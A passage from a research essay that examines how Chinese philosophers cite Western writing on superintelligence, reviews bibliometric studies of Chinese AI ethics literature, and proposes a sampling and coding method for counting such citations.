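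The rule is ancient. In the first century, Seneca told slave owners to treat their inferiors as they would want a superior to treat them. He answers an owner who objects that he has no master by saying that he may yet have one, and mentions Croesus, a king who became a captive. Zhang's reasoning is almost the same, including the possible future superior. The *Great Learning*, one of the four basic Confucian books, says not to practise on those below you what you dislike in those above you (所恶于上，毋以使下). It lacks Seneca's warning about the future, but any educated Chinese historian could have started from it.

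The core of the civilisation contract is therefore an uncited match, which is poor evidence of borrowing. Zhang may have read Vinge, whose essay has been online for decades, but may also have combined a Confucian maxim with the European theory that gave the contract its name. Zhang's references remain unchecked, and a note naming Vinge or Good would change the verdict to cited or changed reuse.

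## What citation counts can and cannot show

Zhai and Peng cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in six notes, while Zhao Tingyang's English chapter never mentions him. Reading individual texts cannot show which practice is more typical of Chinese philosophers. A count of the references in several hundred articles might, but no such count was found. The published studies found on Chinese AI ethics writing count topics, keywords and institutions. None ranks the authors cited or treats superintelligence as a separate subject, so how Bostrom and Kurzweil would rank is unknown.

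### The published studies

The wider field of Chinese scholarship on AI is large. In *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* ("Analysis of AI papers and funded projects in the humanities and social sciences", 2021), Wuhan University's library found 6,188 Chinese articles on AI published since 2017. The librarians searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of journal articles, and kept only articles from journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a selective list.

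The most detailed study of content, *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu 2022), is much smaller. Zhu coded 262 articles from CSSCI journals line by line. Privacy was the most common concern, with 99 mentions, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. The agency category includes the singularity, but also whether a person may marry an AI and whether an AI can be a moral agent, so probably well under 88 articles discuss superintelligence.

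Zhu also counted mentions of ethical guidelines in the articles. Asimov's laws of robotics came third with 37, behind the EU's data protection law (43) and its guidelines for trustworthy AI (40). This fits the evidence that Chinese academics took some of their ideas about dangerous machines from fiction. But the study can show almost nothing about how those ideas first spread, because of the 328 articles Zhu's search returned, 289 were from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier.

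For the Helsinki master's thesis *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, Nan Jiang (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort 844 Chinese and 598 European papers by topic, then corrected the results against 78 papers annotated by hand. One concern Jiang found in Chinese work is uncontrollability, meaning behaviour beyond human understanding or control. This is close to the fifth Western premise, but it also covers systems that are not superintelligent, such as a self-driving car that swerves for no apparent reason.

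Several other studies use CiteSpace, a program that maps research fields. *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* ("AI ethics: state of research, frontiers and governance") covers 1,365 papers. *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* ("Research progress in AI ethics risk based on CiteSpace") compares Chinese and foreign work and finds that Chinese authors concentrate on education, ethical risk and governance. *Research Hotspots and Trends of Educational Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) covers only education. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Hotspots and trends in Chinese AI research"), from the University of Science and Technology of China, covers AI in general and lists ethics as one of four main themes.

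| Study | Database | Years | Chinese papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | CNKI, CSSCI journals only | 2011–2020 | 262 | AI ethics |
| Nan Jiang | CNKI | 2015–2024 | 844 | AI ethics |
| "State of research" | CNKI | 2014–2024 | 1,365 | AI ethics |
| "Research progress" | CNKI and Web of Science | 2014–2024 | Not stated | Ethical risk |
| Luo and colleagues | CNKI | Not stated | 205 | AI ethics in education |
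| "Hotspots and trends" | CSSCI | 2017–2023 | Not stated | AI in general |

The two largest totals for AI ethics come from the same database and nearly the same years, yet one is over 60 per cent higher than the other. How much Chinese writing on AI ethics a researcher counts depends heavily on the search terms and on which journals the researcher accepts.

These studies map keywords and not cited authors because the records that CNKI exports to programs such as CiteSpace contain titles, abstracts, keywords and institutions, but no reference lists. CSSCI's records include references, so a ranking of cited authors has to start there or with lists copied by hand. The newest study found, Li and Jiang's *基于BERTopic的人工智能伦理领域主题挖掘与内容分析* ("Topic mining and content analysis of AI ethics based on BERTopic", 2026), also sorts texts into topics.

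### A hand count of five papers

Five papers that anyone can read free of charge give an idea of what a count of references might find. One is the 2023 article in which Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argued that a computer could be conscious. The others are:

- Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), who asks whether AI will push people off their throne.
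- Zhang Qingxiong (2025), in *从哲学角度探讨人工智能的理解问题和对人生的影响* ("AI's understanding and its influence on human life: a philosophical discussion"), who approaches AI through Descartes, Kant and Hegel.
- Shen Shoutao and Hu Daping (2025), in *AI 焦虑* ("AI anxiety"), who interpret the fear of AI with the help of Heidegger and Marx.
- Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* ("What AI can do and what it should do, from the perspective of science culture"), who want Chinese tradition to guide technology.

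The third column of the next table lists Western works on advanced AI and its risks, including works that dispute the danger.

| Paper | References | Western works on AI risk | Edition | Citation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiaoyang and Ma | 16 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | English, 2014 | Background (definitions) |
| | | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Chinese, 2011 | Support |
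| Wang Xingfu | 9 notes, 8 with a source | Henry Kissinger on ChatGPT | Chinese web page | Background |
| Zhang Qingxiong | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Shen and Hu | 23 | Bostrom, *Deep Utopia* | English, 2024 | Support |
| | | Johnson and Verdicchio, "AI Anxiety" | English, 2017 | Background |
| Wang Qian and Zhang Wei | 29 | Erik Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | English, 2021 | Support, for dismissing a takeover |
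| | | Iason Gabriel on alignment | English, 2020 | Background |
| | | Erez Firt on alignment | English, 2023 | Support |

Six of the eight Western works are in English, which fits the other evidence that Chinese philosophers now read such texts directly. But the totals depend on what counts as a work on AI risk. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei also cite Norbert Wiener, and including his book on automation would raise their total from three to four.

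The five papers cite 74 works, counting each work once per paper. Bostrom wrote two of these works and Kurzweil one. The most cited author is Wang Qian, with six works, all cited by Wang Qian and Zhang Wei. A ranking that includes self-citations can therefore put a productive author above one who influenced many others.

These five papers cannot represent the field, because they were chosen only for being openly available. All of them appeared after ChatGPT, two are by philosophers at Fudan, and two are from the same journal. Even a random sample of five would be weak evidence about the field. Two of the five cite Bostrom, and in a random sample that would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 per cent for the share of papers in the whole field that cite him.

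### Where a count goes wrong

A citation count covers only the texts that a search finds, and a search can miss most of the relevant ones. Zhu searched for the exact phrase 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"), which does not appear in the title, abstract or keywords of any of the five papers. Academic indexes usually omit newspaper articles and online essays, which carry no references anyway. Liu Liyuan's Wenhui Bao article of April 2015 would add nothing to the count for Tim Urban or Kurzweil, although its figures very probably go back to them.

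A search can also return texts that do not belong, such as translations of Western articles. In 2026 the journal of Jishou University published *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The obscure politics of AI"), Pan Jinqian's translation of an article by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Its references include Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Unless the researchers exclude translations, a program will count these as citations by Chinese authors, though a European author chose them.

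Some texts lose their references before they reach a reader or a database. In one text, Zhang Qingxiong quotes a long sentence of Kant's on transcendental illusion without a note. The monthly *Social Sciences Digest* condensed this text from an article in the journal *Philosophical Analysis*, and the original may well have notes. A program that processed only the digest would record no citations by Zhang Qingxiong.

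Inconsistent names also make citations hard to count. Shen and Hu write Bostrom's name as 波斯特罗姆, the sixth Chinese spelling mentioned so far, and their reference list has him as "NICK B.", apparently because somebody took his first name for his surname. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma list him normally as "Bostrom, N.", so a program searching for that form would miss Shen and Hu's citation. Kurzweil's name varies even in citations of the same edition. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma list the 2011 translation of *The Singularity Is Near* under 库兹韦尔, but Xie Hongming, Chen Liang and Yang Yingnan (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突？* ("How should we understand the ethical conflicts of AI?"), list it under "Kurzweil R".

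Counting each spelling of an author's name separately can lower the author's rank. In an invented example, 30 papers cite Bostrom, 12 of them under "Bostrom N", 10 under 波斯特洛姆, five under 博斯特罗姆 and three under "NICK B." An author with 13 citations under a single spelling would rank above him.

Notes can also be wrong. Wang Xingfu quotes Heidegger's claim that modern technology makes demands on nature, but the note cites page 932 of Walter Benjamin's *One-Way Street*, so a database would credit the passage to Benjamin. The same note credits two quotations to page 91 of that book, so Heidegger's title probably dropped out when somebody merged three notes into one.

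Authors often use famous ideas without citing a source. Wang Xingfu sets out Asimov's three laws and gives his name and the year 1942, but no reference. Shen and Hu use 技术奇点 ("technological singularity") four times without a source, and they reject Kurzweil's vision of the future by name without including him in their reference list. A count of references would miss both Asimov and Kurzweil in these papers, but a full-text search would find them.

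Wang Qian and Zhang Wei use the phrase 人有人的用处 (roughly, "people have their own uses"), which is the Chinese title of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They credit Wiener and cite a 1988 English edition, but the wording comes from the Chinese translation. A citation count would therefore identify the right author but mislead readers about the edition.

Wiener's English title is a plea to treat people humanely, whereas the Chinese one sounds like a claim that machines will never make people useless. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei treat it as Wiener's proposition and devote the first part of their article to how it can remain true. Their English abstract renders the phrase as "ensuring humanity's unique purpose", so a search of English abstracts for Wiener's title would miss their article.

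### What a correct count would leave out

Even an accurate citation count is weak evidence of where an argument came from. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma cite Bostrom four times, always for his definition of superintelligence or its three forms (faster minds, large groups of minds and better minds). Their page numbers run from 162 to 172, more than a hundred too high for the printed book, so they probably used an electronic copy. A ranking by citations would credit Bostrom with influencing their article, but its picture of AI enslaving humanity comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which machines live off human bodies.

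The same article relies more heavily on Kurzweil. It introduces his date of 2045 as a prediction, and two sections later uses it to conclude that AI more intelligent than people will inevitably appear. A forecast is weak support for that conclusion, and a citation count would not show that the argument depends on one.

Wang Xingfu, by contrast, cites neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil. Wang argues that if an AI improves quickly and comes to far exceed human abilities, it no longer makes sense to argue about whether it is conscious. For Wang, the real challenge is whether people have made something that can escape their control entirely. Wang thus drops the self-consciousness condition that Zhao and Yu Hai relied on, and comes closer to Bostrom's position on control than anything in the other four papers. Judged by its references alone, however, Wang's paper would rank among the least influenced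 by Western work on superintelligence.

A high count for Bostrom would still be good evidence that Chinese authors know his work, because translated articles are the only source of error described here that would clearly inflate it. Lost notes, split names and uncredited ideas all reduce his total, so a low count would be much weaker evidence that they do not know it.

### A better study

The population should be Chinese-language articles that discuss machines more intelligent than people, whatever their authors call them. No single term will find these. A full-text search could use a string such as:

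(超级智能 OR 超智能 OR 超级智慧 OR 超级人工智能 OR 超人工智能 OR 奇点 OR 智能爆炸 OR 智力爆炸 OR 强人工智能) AND (人类) AND (威胁 OR 失控 OR 毁灭 OR 取代 OR 统治)

The last group, which means "threat", "loss of control", "destruction", "replace" and "rule", is there because 奇点 alone would return thousands of papers in mathematics and physics. The researchers would have to save the full list of results on the day of the search, because the results can change. When Zhu repeated the same search, it returned 328 results in January and March 2021, 332 in July, and many more in January 2022. A CNKI staff member explained that journals sometimes submit articles late or ask the database to delay them.

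The next step is to draw a random sample. To estimate the share of articles that cite Bostrom to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the study needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

articles. The 0.5 is the least favourable assumption about the true share. Anyone who wants equally precise figures for each period needs that many from each. Sensible divisions would be AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The articles from before AlphaGo are probably few enough to read in full. Books, newspapers and widely shared online essays should form a separate sample, with mentions in the text counted in place of references.

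A language model could do the first sorting, as in Nan Jiang's thesis, if people check a random part of its work. Suppose the model reports that 30 per cent of the articles found really discuss superintelligence. Suppose the check shows that it recognises 90 per cent of the articles that do and wrongly includes 10 per cent of those that do not. The true share is then

(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 25 per cent

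Before counting cited authors, the team needs a table that matches every spelling of a name to one person, so that 波斯特洛姆 and "NICK B." are both counted as Nick Bostrom. The count should leave out self-citations and translated articles, or report them separately.

One pair of coders would then record each reference to a Western work on AI risk, the edition cited and the function of the reference. A second pair would look for the six premises in copies of the articles with names and notes removed, so that a reference to Bostrom could not lead them to see his argument where it is missing. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether the orthogonality premise appears more often in articles that cite Bostrom than in those that don't. If it doesn't, many of the references to him are probably background. Coding a sample of English-language articles in the same way would show whether Chinese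 philosophers cite him unusually often.

The two coders in each pair must work independently, because a citation's function is often debatable. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma's use of Kurzweil could pass for background on a quick reading. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify 100 references as "support" or "other". The first chooses "support" 60 times and the second 50 times. They agree on "support" in 45 cases and on "other" in 35, so they agree on 80 per cent. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Many researchers would ask for at least 0.7 or 0.8. The coders would then have to sharpen their definitions and classify a fresh set of references, because agreement on cases they have already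 discussed proves very little.
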